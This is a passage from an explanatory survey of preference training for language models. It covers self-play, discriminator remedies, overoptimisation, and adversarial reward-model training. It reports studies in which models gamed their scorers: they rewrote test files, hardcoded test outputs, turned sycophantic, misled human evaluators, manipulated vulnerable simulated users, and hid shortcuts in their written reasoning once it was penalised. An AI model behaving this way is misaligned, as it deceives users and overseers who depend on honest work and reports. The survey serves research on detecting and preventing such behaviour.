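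Self-play is the simplest way to look for the equilibrium. The policy writes two responses to a prompt, and training rewards the one that the preference model favours. But the policy's opponent then changes as fast as the policy does, which can lead to cycles. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, steadies the opponent by blending the current policy with the reference model. They proved that the latest policy then converges to the equilibrium, without averaging over past policies. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. The guaranteed convergence is slow, since with β = 0.1 the bound takes about 8,000 rounds to fall to 0.1. The proof also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which a neural network cannot.

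They tested the idea on summaries, with the largest PaLM 2 model as the judge. The table shows how often people-style comparisons by this judge favoured each policy over an RLHF model:

| Weight of the reference model in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
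| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Training against a fixed opponent gave by far the worst results, probably because the policy learned to beat it early and then had little left to learn. The policy with a weight of 0.125 also beat the self-play policy in 59.2% of direct comparisons. But the win rates go up and down between weights of 0.125 and 0.375, which suggests differences of several points may be noise. The RLHF model also learned from a different kind of scorer, so the table is better evidence about the choice of opponent than about whether Nash learning beats RLHF.

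Two other runs used a moving average of the policy's past weights as the opponent. In one, the averaged policy won 51.0% of comparisons with the RLHF model, while the final policy won 32.0%. In the other, which averaged over a shorter period, the two were almost equal, at 47.7% and 46.8%.

In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied self-play for policies with adjustable weights, such as neural networks. They showed that a basic version is equivalent to IPO with fresh responses, and proved that it converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. They could not tell whether weaker penalties cause instability or whether their proof requires a stronger penalty than necessary. In small experiments with a weak penalty, the policy sometimes got worse during training.

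Their method, Nash Prox, adds a second KL penalty towards a slowly updated average of the policy's weights. The original penalty still determines the target, and the second only limits how quickly the policy moves. This resembles raising β in the two-response calculation, where the penalty was also measured from a recent policy and so did not change the target.

In an artificial game with circular preferences, Nash Prox came closest to the equilibrium and online DPO diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues then trained Gemma-3-4B as a chat model. According to a larger Gemma model, Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%, with margins of error of 1.7 points. The second penalty is the main difference between Nash Prox and online IPO, so comparing them comes close to isolating its effect. Online DPO also beat online IPO, in 52.8% of comparisons, even though it had diverged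 in the artificial game. Circular preferences may therefore have mattered little in the chat experiment.

### Remedies for unstable discriminators

Discriminator training uses similar ideas, along with some of its own. The table shows which of them researchers have tested by changing one component and keeping the rest of the method:

| Remedy | Measure | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator warm-up (Chi and colleagues) | GPT-4o score | 50.8 | 49.0 |
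| Policy warm-up (Chi and colleagues) | GPT-4o score | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Older responses in the critic's training (Cai and colleagues) | Accuracy on DeepMath | 41.3% | 35.4% |
| Older responses in the discriminator's training (Ma and colleagues) | Average score, Qwen3.5-27B as judge | 43.9 | 42.6 |
| Update gate, replay buffer and averaged judge (Bou and colleagues) | – | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |

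#### Starting from a balanced position

GAD warms up both the policy and the discriminator before they compete. When Chi and colleagues skipped the discriminator's warm-up, Qwen2.5-7B ended slightly below the 49.2 that SFT alone achieved, and its average on three other test sets fell from 50.0 to 47.7, also below SFT. The policy had already trained for an epoch on the reference answers, and the untrained discriminator could not give it useful feedback. Skipping the policy's warm-up caused the opposite imbalance, because the discriminator could easily recognise the policy's responses. This did less harm, with an average of 49.7 on the other test sets.

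A larger discriminator did not help GAD either. Replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the score of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 48.9 to 47.8. Larger judges worked better in RAL, which may be because RAL limits how often a successful judge can update and its main tests had correct answers for the judge to discover. On open-ended chat, a larger discriminator may just get better at recognising style.

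#### Limiting the size of the reward

GAD's policy trains on the discriminator's raw score, which has no upper or lower limit. VARL and RAL use the probability that a response came from the references, which stays between 0 and 1. Damani and colleagues argue that unbounded rewards make policy updates noisier, because a few extreme scores can dominate them. Bou and colleagues also chose probabilities, because training was more stable with them.

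In the two-response calculation, this change stops the cycle. With β = 0.5 and the probability p/(p + π) as the reward, the policy gives A with probability 0.45, 0.64 and 0.72 over three rounds and approaches 0.8 smoothly. Near the target, the difference between the two rewards is only about a quarter as large as before, which is like making β four times larger. GRPO's rescaling would remove much of this benefit, though extreme scores would still have less influence.

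VARL has another reason to avoid raw scores. Its verifier gives every wrong answer a reward of zero, but a correct answer with a 10% chance of being human-written would have a raw score of −2.2, so the policy would get a higher reward for a wrong answer.

#### Keeping older responses

Cai and colleagues ran the clearest test of training on older responses. In RARO, half of the critic's training examples normally come from a replay buffer, a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began oscillating severely after about 300 steps. The policy seemed to be cycling through tricks that the critic no longer detected. Eventually the critic labelled every comparison a tie, which left the policy with nothing to learn from. Accuracy ended up about the same as with SFT.

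RARO's accuracy also fell to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, which made the policy's reward much more variable, and to 38.6% when the critic couldn't declare a tie. With the full method, rewards still oscillated on poetry, although quality improved overall. Cai and colleagues suggest that some of the oscillation may reflect real ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good.

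Ma and colleagues added a similar store to GAD in September 2026 and called it persistent negatives. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covers about 16 updates. The policy still trains only on fresh responses, and the discriminator trains on the same number of examples as before.

In the two-response example, the ideal score for A starts 2.77 above the score for B. If the pool includes responses from when the policy gave A half the time, the discriminator trains on a mixture with 35% A, and the difference falls to 2.01. The reward therefore changes less when the policy changes suddenly. Ma and colleagues' own analysis implies that GRPO's rescaling would cancel this reduction when there are only two responses. The pool affects GRPO only when it changes the order of the scores or, in a group with at least three different scores, their relative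 spacing.

Old responses also introduce a lag. If the policy reached the target of 80% while half of the pool's responses were still B, the ideal score would still favour A by 0.77. Ma and colleagues proved that a pool makes the learned reward more accurate if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds through this lag. They assumed this condition rather than proving that it holds in a real training run.

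The chat results support the method. Policies trained with persistent negatives scored 1.0 to 2.0 points higher than those trained with GAD when averaged over four test sets, depending on the policy and the judge, and scored higher in all 24 combinations of policy, judge and test set. These comparisons share prompts and answers, so they are much weaker evidence than 24 independent tests, but Ma and colleagues also repeated the training with three random seeds.

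The evidence that the pool improves chat scores by steadying the discriminator is weaker. In one run of 748 updates per method, the discriminator's accuracy on the current policy's responses fell below 50% six times with GAD and once with the pool, so such dips were rare even without the pool. Average accuracy was about 90% for both methods, so neither policy came close to matching the references. The pool may have helped mainly by showing the discriminator a wider variety of mistakes.

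#### Slowing the judge down

After a warm-up period, RAL's update gate skips the judge's updates whenever the judge's recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. This gives the policy time to improve. But the policy could learn to exploit a judge that stays fixed, so the judge has to update after at most 20 or 50 skipped steps, depending on the task.

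For the grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues added a replay buffer and an averaged judge. The buffer covers the last 500 batches, far more than Ma and colleagues' pool, and supplies a third of the judge's training examples. The averaged judge is a second copy of the judge that scores the policy's responses. Each update moves its weights 0.5% of the way towards the weights of the judge being trained, so it takes about 140 updates to absorb half of a change. Averaging smooths out sudden changes in the reward, but it also adds a delay, which made the swings larger in the two-response calculation. A slower average is therefore not always more stable.

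These techniques did not stop the cycles. The judge's accuracy on new abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, while its accuracy on old ones stayed high. RAL's policy seems to have kept finding new features that fooled the judge for a while, whereas when RARO failed without a buffer, old tricks started working again. The policy's success at fooling outside evaluators also rose and fell during training, so the final result depends partly on which checkpoint the developers keep.

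## How do models exploit the scorer that trains them?

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score higher than they deserve. A few of these scoring errors can spoil a policy, whether the scorer is a reward model, a discriminator or a person. The policy can exploit them without knowing anything about the scorer or intending to deceive it.

### Why optimisation finds the errors

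Suppose a reward model scores 999 of every 1,000 responses accurately and overrates the remaining one by 5 points. Its average error on a random sample is only 0.005 points, so it looks accurate. But if all the other responses score the same and β = 0.5, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the overrated response by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its probability from 0.1% to 96%.

Random error in the scores has a milder effect. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out what happens when a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. The expected quality of a response is then

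average quality + (score − average score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 points above the mean is on average only 2 points better than the mean, and one that scores 6 points above is 3 points better. With random error of this kind, average quality rises more slowly than the score, but it can't fall as the score increases.

Quality falls only if the errors follow a different pattern, such as growing as responses become more unusual. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that optimisation pushes the policy towards responses that were rare in the scorer's training data. For these responses, features that usually accompany quality, such as length or a confident tone, can dominate the score. They also argue that any single score combines many qualities into one number, so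 a valid proof and an invented one can score the same. The policy then tends towards whichever is easier to produce.

Wang and colleagues describe four ways a policy can exploit its scorer. It can exaggerate surface features such as length and flattery, guess an answer and invent the reasoning, appeal to a judge's biases, or tamper with the test itself. They expect policies to progress from exaggerating surface features to tampering as models become more capable. But in Damani and colleagues' experiments, a model with only 3 billion parameters learned to rewrite its test file after SFT on examples that included some cheating.

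### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues named this problem overoptimisation and were the first to measure it carefully. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to define true quality, because human judgements would have been too expensive. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

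They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged, but the picked responses follow a different distribution from the original policy's. The KL divergence between the two is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

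Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using experiments with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

The next table uses made-up constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve:

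| Responses per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,408 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25, and then declines. The proxy's score keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score won't see the decline. In this example, though, the peak is broad, and any n between 100 and 60,000 gives at least 93% of the maximum true reward.

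Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n sampling did for the same gain. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n sampling the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. At equal proxy scores the two methods were much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for another.

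Larger proxy reward models and more data both raised the true reward. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but didn't exploit the proxy more. The true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for the 1.2-billion-parameter one.

These experiments were simpler than real training because the gold model's labels were perfectly consistent and the proxies were similar models learning to copy it. People's labels are noisier, and people make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

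### How far the data lets a policy go

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They start from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible response is drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

A dataset of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses. Since the labels contain no information about any other response, the policy can expect only average quality outside the data. The best it can do is to pick the best response within the data, and the best of 2M random draws is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. A limit of K on the KL divergence sets a second ceiling, σ√(2K). If every labelled response is a possible answer to every prompt, the two combine into

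gain ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2M)))

With 600 comparisons, the ceiling from the data is 3.8σ, and increasing the KL divergence beyond 7.1 can't raise it. With 300,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 5.2σ and the KL threshold is 13.3. So 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%, and each doubling of the data raises the useful KL limit by about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest true reward. These peaks grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, log M explained 99.0%, √M explained 80.3%, and M explained 57.1%. The results for that proxy therefore show steeply diminishing returns but don't clearly separate √(log M) from log M. The results for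 the larger proxies supported √(log M) more clearly.

The rule is a rough guide to setting a KL limit. It treats responses as unrelated, although in practice a label on one response gives information about similar ones. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy. They used the gold model to find each peak, but a developer who had such a model would train on it directly.

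### Overoptimisation without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but its results follow the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. SLiC is a similar method whose loss on a pair reaches zero once the gap between the two responses is large enough. They tried seven KL penalty strengths for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

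As the policies moved away from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Policies with a weak penalty typically did best after a quarter of the data. The 1-billion-parameter model showed signs of overoptimisation almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to it, and showed little or none with IPO, which aims for a finite gap. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well.

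DPO's implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), scores every possible response, including those in no training pair. The DPO policy is by construction optimal for this reward, so if the reward overrates an unseen response, the policy already produces that response too often. An RLHF policy, by contrast, has to sample an overrated response before it can exploit it.

The DPO loss does little to prevent such errors, as the earlier example with one preference pair and a third, unseen response showed. The same problem arises when labels contradict each other. Suppose one labeller prefers response 1 to response 2, another prefers 2 to 1, and response 3 is in neither pair. If the reference model makes responses 1 and 2 equally likely, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss, whether it gives each of them 50% or gives each 0.1% and response 3 the other 99.8%. When Rafailov and colleagues trained a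 small network on a single preference between two sequences of actions, all three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the data.

Among models of the same size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs predicted the win rate. A fall in the probability of the chosen responses didn't reliably predict a decline in win rate either, because win rates improved during the first part of that fall. Adding a length penalty changed the curves but didn't remove the decline in win rate.

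Some researchers might call this overfitting and reserve "reward hacking" for cases with a separate reward. Either way, the results complicate Wang and colleagues' claim that exploitation gets worse as models improve. Larger policies did no worse in Gao and colleagues' experiments and did better in these. But both sets of experiments used fairly small models that gave single responses and had no tests or tools to tamper with.

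### Two tests with frozen scorers

A policy can also exploit a discriminator that stops learning. Chi and colleagues tested this with their method GAD, which normally updates the discriminator alongside the policy. They ran SFT on the policy for one epoch, then paused it while they trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs. Finally, they froze the discriminator and used its scores to train the policy.

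After about 300 steps, the policy began to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens. The GPT-5-Chat answers it was supposed to imitate averaged 329 tokens on the main test. The discriminator had probably seen few such long responses from the policy, so it hadn't learned to give them lower scores. With the usual updates, response length didn't jump like this over thousands of steps.

Bou and colleagues saw a different failure when they trained a policy to write research abstracts. They showed a frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, a generated abstract alongside a real one and asked it to pick the real one. The policy received a reward of 1 if the judge picked the generated abstract and 0 otherwise.

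The reward rose steadily during training, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, although their wording differed. Any one of these abstracts might be convincing, and a judge that is shown one pair at a time can't detect the repetition. A judge that trains alongside the policy can learn that an abstract about oysters is almost certainly generated, which may be why the abstracts stayed varied when Bou and colleagues used such a judge.

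The GAD test isolates the effect of freezing the scorer better than Bou and colleagues' test does. Their frozen judge was a different model from their updated one, made a different kind of comparison and had never trained on the reference abstracts. Some of the updated judge's benefit may have come from training on those abstracts rather than from continued updates.

### High scores for gibberish

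Reward models can also give high scores to meaningless text. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for such text. One of the reward models they targeted ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. In one experiment, all 800 meaningless responses scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts.

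The reward model gave random strings of tokens very low scores, so it did not reward nonsense in general. Its errors were rare, and it took optimisation to find them. A benchmark that samples ordinary responses would almost never include one.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched outside natural language and used no KL penalty. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce the same gibberish if the policy starts from fluent text and stays close to it. But their result shows that a high benchmark rank is poor evidence that a reward model can withstand optimisation, which is one reason some developers train reward models on adversarial examples.

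### When the scorer is a person

People also overrate some responses, and a policy can learn which ones. Unlike someone who deliberately corrupts labels, a person who approves of a persuasive but wrong answer has made an honest mistake, but training still reinforces the answer.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined how models exploit their scorer in question answering and programming. With an imperfect training reward, the model learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on a perfect reward, which gave credit only for correct answers and programs that passed every test.

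The second model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. The reward for questions did not depend on the explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often answered that they were unsure. The researchers concluded that the first model had learned to exploit people's weaknesses because of the imperfect reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. Developers who relied on approval alone could therefore miss a real improvement in accuracy.

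Users may also reward responses that are bad for them. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

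This kind of targeting is hard to find by reading random conversations. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a reviewer who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Williams and Carroll used simulated users, so their experiments show that training on user feedback can produce this targeting, but not how often it does so in real products.

OpenAI has described a milder case in a real product. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the model noticeably more flattering and agreeable, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Because the update combined several changes, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

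### Penalising the model's written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes includes a statement that the model is taking a shortcut. Google has evidence that penalising such statements can hide the shortcuts instead of preventing them.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small, and none of Google's production models came from it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

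The share of its shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 at the end. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number of mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the change. A developer who had tracked only those mentions would have concluded that the penalty was working. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

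### KL penalties and early stopping

A KL penalty is the standard protection against exploitation, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked no better than stopping training early. When they varied the penalty's weight, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point. It also raised the proxy's score at a given distance, with no measurable gain in true reward.

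They caution that this result may depend heavily on their settings. PPO already limits how fast the policy changes, so an explicit penalty may add less. In Ziegler and colleagues' early experiments, the policy wrote repetitive nonsense without the penalty, so the penalty clearly did more there than save training time.

Even a strict KL limit can allow serious harm if it is concentrated on a few users. Suppose the policy behaves normally with 98% of users, but always gives the other 2% a manipulative response that the reference model would write once in 1,000 times. The KL divergence is log 1,000, or 6.9, for the targeted users and zero for everyone else. The average is 0.14, far below the peak in the best-of-n example. A limit on the average would barely restrict this behaviour, which resembles what Williams and Carroll's models learned.

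To know when to stop training early, the developer needs a measure of true quality that is separate from the score the policy is maximising. A modest number of trusted judgements may be enough, since the developer uses them only to compare checkpoints. But if the developer uses the same test to choose among many checkpoints, they start to optimise against that test too.

### Writing penalties during training

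Stopping training early gives up whatever the policy could still have learned from the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynalize, a method developed mainly at the health company Sword Health and meant to make longer training safe. A language model looks for recurring bad behavior during training and writes a penalty for each kind it finds.

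Every five training steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses along with their scores. It looks for undesirable patterns in the responses that training is about to reinforce, and can add one new penalty to a list. A penalty needs evidence from responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every response against the whole list, and the policy's reward becomes

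R = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties that apply

Dynalize drops a penalty from the list when no sampled response triggers it any more. The pattern search and list updates run in the background, so they don't delay training.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks. For counselling, the reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. For stories, it had learned from readers' preferences. They estimated true quality with a separate benchmark for each task, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench Creative Writing for stories. The table gives each run's best score and its average over the last 50 steps:

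| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, end | Stories, best | Stories, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. Almost all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither word is a fault in a single response, so a reward model that scores responses one at a time has no basis for lowering the score.

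The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The story prompts came from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, and the share of reasoning texts that named the forum grew from 1% to 59%.

Penalties reduced these habits but did not eliminate them. In counselling, Dynalize found 20 patterns over the run. At the end, replies contained more than four of them on average when the policy was trained on the reward model alone, and fewer than two when it was trained with Dynalize. The rarer patterns disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate.

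A fairer test compares Dynalize with stopping training at the best checkpoint. On counselling, the best checkpoint without penalties scored 3.69, so stopping there would have achieved two thirds of the improvement from 3.39 to 3.84. On stories, stopping at the best checkpoint would have achieved 60% of the improvement. Dynalize still finished ahead of the best early stop on both tasks, and its scores fell much less after the peak.

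Another doubt is that GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so it might have scored responses higher for avoiding the habits its penalties target. Baldo and colleagues repeated the judging with other models, and training with penalties still led to higher scores. With Kimi-K3 as the judge, for example, the averages over the last 50 steps were 4.05 with penalties and 3.59 without. The largest gain was on the benchmark's measure of natural, unformulaic writing, which is close to what the penalties target, but scores for clinical competence and ethical conduct also improved.

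Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in several responses, and only if the model that writes the penalties classifies it as undesirable. It would probably do worse against errors that model can't detect, such as a plausible but false clinical claim. It also requires the extra work of checking every response.

### Retraining the scorer

Researchers can also use the discovered habits to correct the reward model. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling by adding about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the chosen response scored high and showed none of the habits, while the rejected response showed at least one. They retrained the reward model with these pairs, then used it to train a new policy.

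The policy exploited this reward model too. Benchmark scores rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising, and the policy's new habits mostly differed from the old ones. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs had barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, so this standard check did not show whether the reward model had become harder to exploit. Adding Dynalize's penalties to the retrained reward model again improved the results.

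The reward model was retrained only once and then stayed fixed, so this is weak evidence against refreshing the labels throughout training. In Ye and Benton's experiments, a regularly updated scorer did far better than a frozen one. A one-off correction removes the errors that the last policy found, while regular updates can also correct those that the current policy is starting to exploit, if the source of the new labels can recognise them.

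## Does an opponent that searches for failures make the feedback better?

Methods such as Dynalize correct for a reward model's errors only after the policy has begun to exploit them. Another approach is to train an opponent by rewarding it for finding errors. Developers can use the errors it finds to correct the reward model before training the policy, or build the opponent into the policy's training.

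The opponent's reward is also a proxy, so the opponent can exploit it. To judge such a method, it helps to write down what each player is rewarded for and look for ways to earn that reward without improving the policy.

### Attacking the reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to write bad responses that a reward model scores highly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model to recognise bad responses. If R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the second one, the attacker's reward is

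R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. Otherwise the reward is much lower. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12, so most of the reward comes from a low R₂. The scores in this example are invented, with λ = 10 and an average R₁ of 0:

| Response | R₁ | R₂ | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish that only the first model overrates | 1 | −3 | 31 |
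| Good answer that the second model underrates | 1 | −3 | 31 |
| Flattering falsehood that both models overrate | 2 | 2 | −18 |

The attacker gets as much reward for the good answer as for the gibberish, and retraining on the good answer would make the reward model worse. The attacker's reward also strongly discourages the falsehood, which is a real error that both models share.

Most of the attacks exposed real errors. Human evaluators rated the attack as the worse response in every pair for one leading reward model, 83% for a second and 79% for a third. Policies trained for too long against the same reward models produced such failures in only 18% to 24% of pairs. Each reward model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Model judges missed many of these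 failures. For the second reward model, Llama 405B rated the attack as worse in only 24% of pairs.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each with an ordinary response labeled as chosen and an attack labeled as rejected. They then retrained the model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, their attacks no longer worked. Policies trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. But in a test with a known true reward, the best score rose only slightly, so a developer who can stop training at the right moment would gain much less. The full procedure also used three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF.

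A simpler method needs no trained attacker. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) altered responses automatically, for example by misspelling words, swapping tokens or inserting unrelated sentences. They penalised the reward model whenever an altered response outscored the original. They also trained it to rank responses correctly after small changes to its internal representation of each token.

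Policies trained with these reward models drifted less from the reference model, and a judge model slightly preferred their responses. With a KL weight of 0.02, they won 46.1% of comparisons with policies trained with an ordinary reward model and lost 39.9%. With a weight of 0.01, they won 46.3% and lost 42.6%. Smaller drift alone probably doesn't explain the preference. Doubling the KL weight with the ordinary reward model should also reduce drift, but it lowered the policy's win rate against the starting model from 55.5% to 52.5%.

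Training against one kind of edit often gave little protection against another. The combined training reduced the success rate of simple spelling and word edits from 93% to 63%, but attacks that used a language model to suggest natural-looking replacements still succeeded 97% of the time, down from 99%. Those attacks needed an average of 83 edits, up from 49.

### Training a detector alongside the attacker

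Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) keeps the reward model fixed and trains a detector for responses that exploit it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call the attacker the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuinely good. The Hacker's reward is

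R + λ log A

minus a KL penalty, where R is the reward model's score. The Hacker therefore looks for responses that score highly and escape detection.

An excellent answer also earns a high R and a high A, so this formula doesn't require those responses to be bad. If the Auditor learned to flag everything the Hacker wrote, it would penalise real improvements. Beigi and colleagues therefore select the Hacker's responses by two criteria. The response should score well above the one people preferred, and the direction in which its activations differ from the rejected response's should not match the direction for the preferred response. An unusually good answer could still meet both criteria, so some of the Auditor's training labels may be wrong.

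In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward

R · A^γ

where γ controls how severely the Auditor cuts the reward. In a test on high-scoring responses, the Auditor's average output was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, a response with the first value keeps 79% of its reward, and one with the second keeps 4%.

The formula works only for positive rewards. If R is −2, an A of 0.21 changes the reward to −0.09, so detecting an exploit would increase its reward. Developers therefore have to put the scores on a positive scale first.

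The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed, and test gaming is how often it cheated on programming tests, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Test gaming | Programs that passed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
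| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Most of the reduction in both kinds of exploitation came from retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses. The Auditor cut sycophancy by another 7 points and test gaming by another 14, and it preserved more helpfulness. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But their Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains, so the policy might get around it too in a longer run.

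Training a Hacker can also have side effects. When one was rewarded only for gaming programming tests, its rate of sycophancy also rose, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the Hacker separate from the model they release.

### Errors that both players share

Wang and colleagues warn that when a policy and its scorer adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. If the people who labelled the preference data liked flattery, two reward models trained on that data will probably both overrate it, and Adv-RM's attacker will then avoid flattering responses. Beigi and colleagues say this is why Adv-RM reduced sycophancy less than ARA did.

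ARA has a similar weakness. Its examples of good responses come from the preference data, so the Auditor could learn that flattery is a sign of quality. Beigi and colleagues reduced this risk by checking those examples against a separate measure for each task, but they acknowledge that ARA may miss failures caused by faults in the preference data. Finding an error that both players share requires information from outside the game.

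### A critic that has to be right

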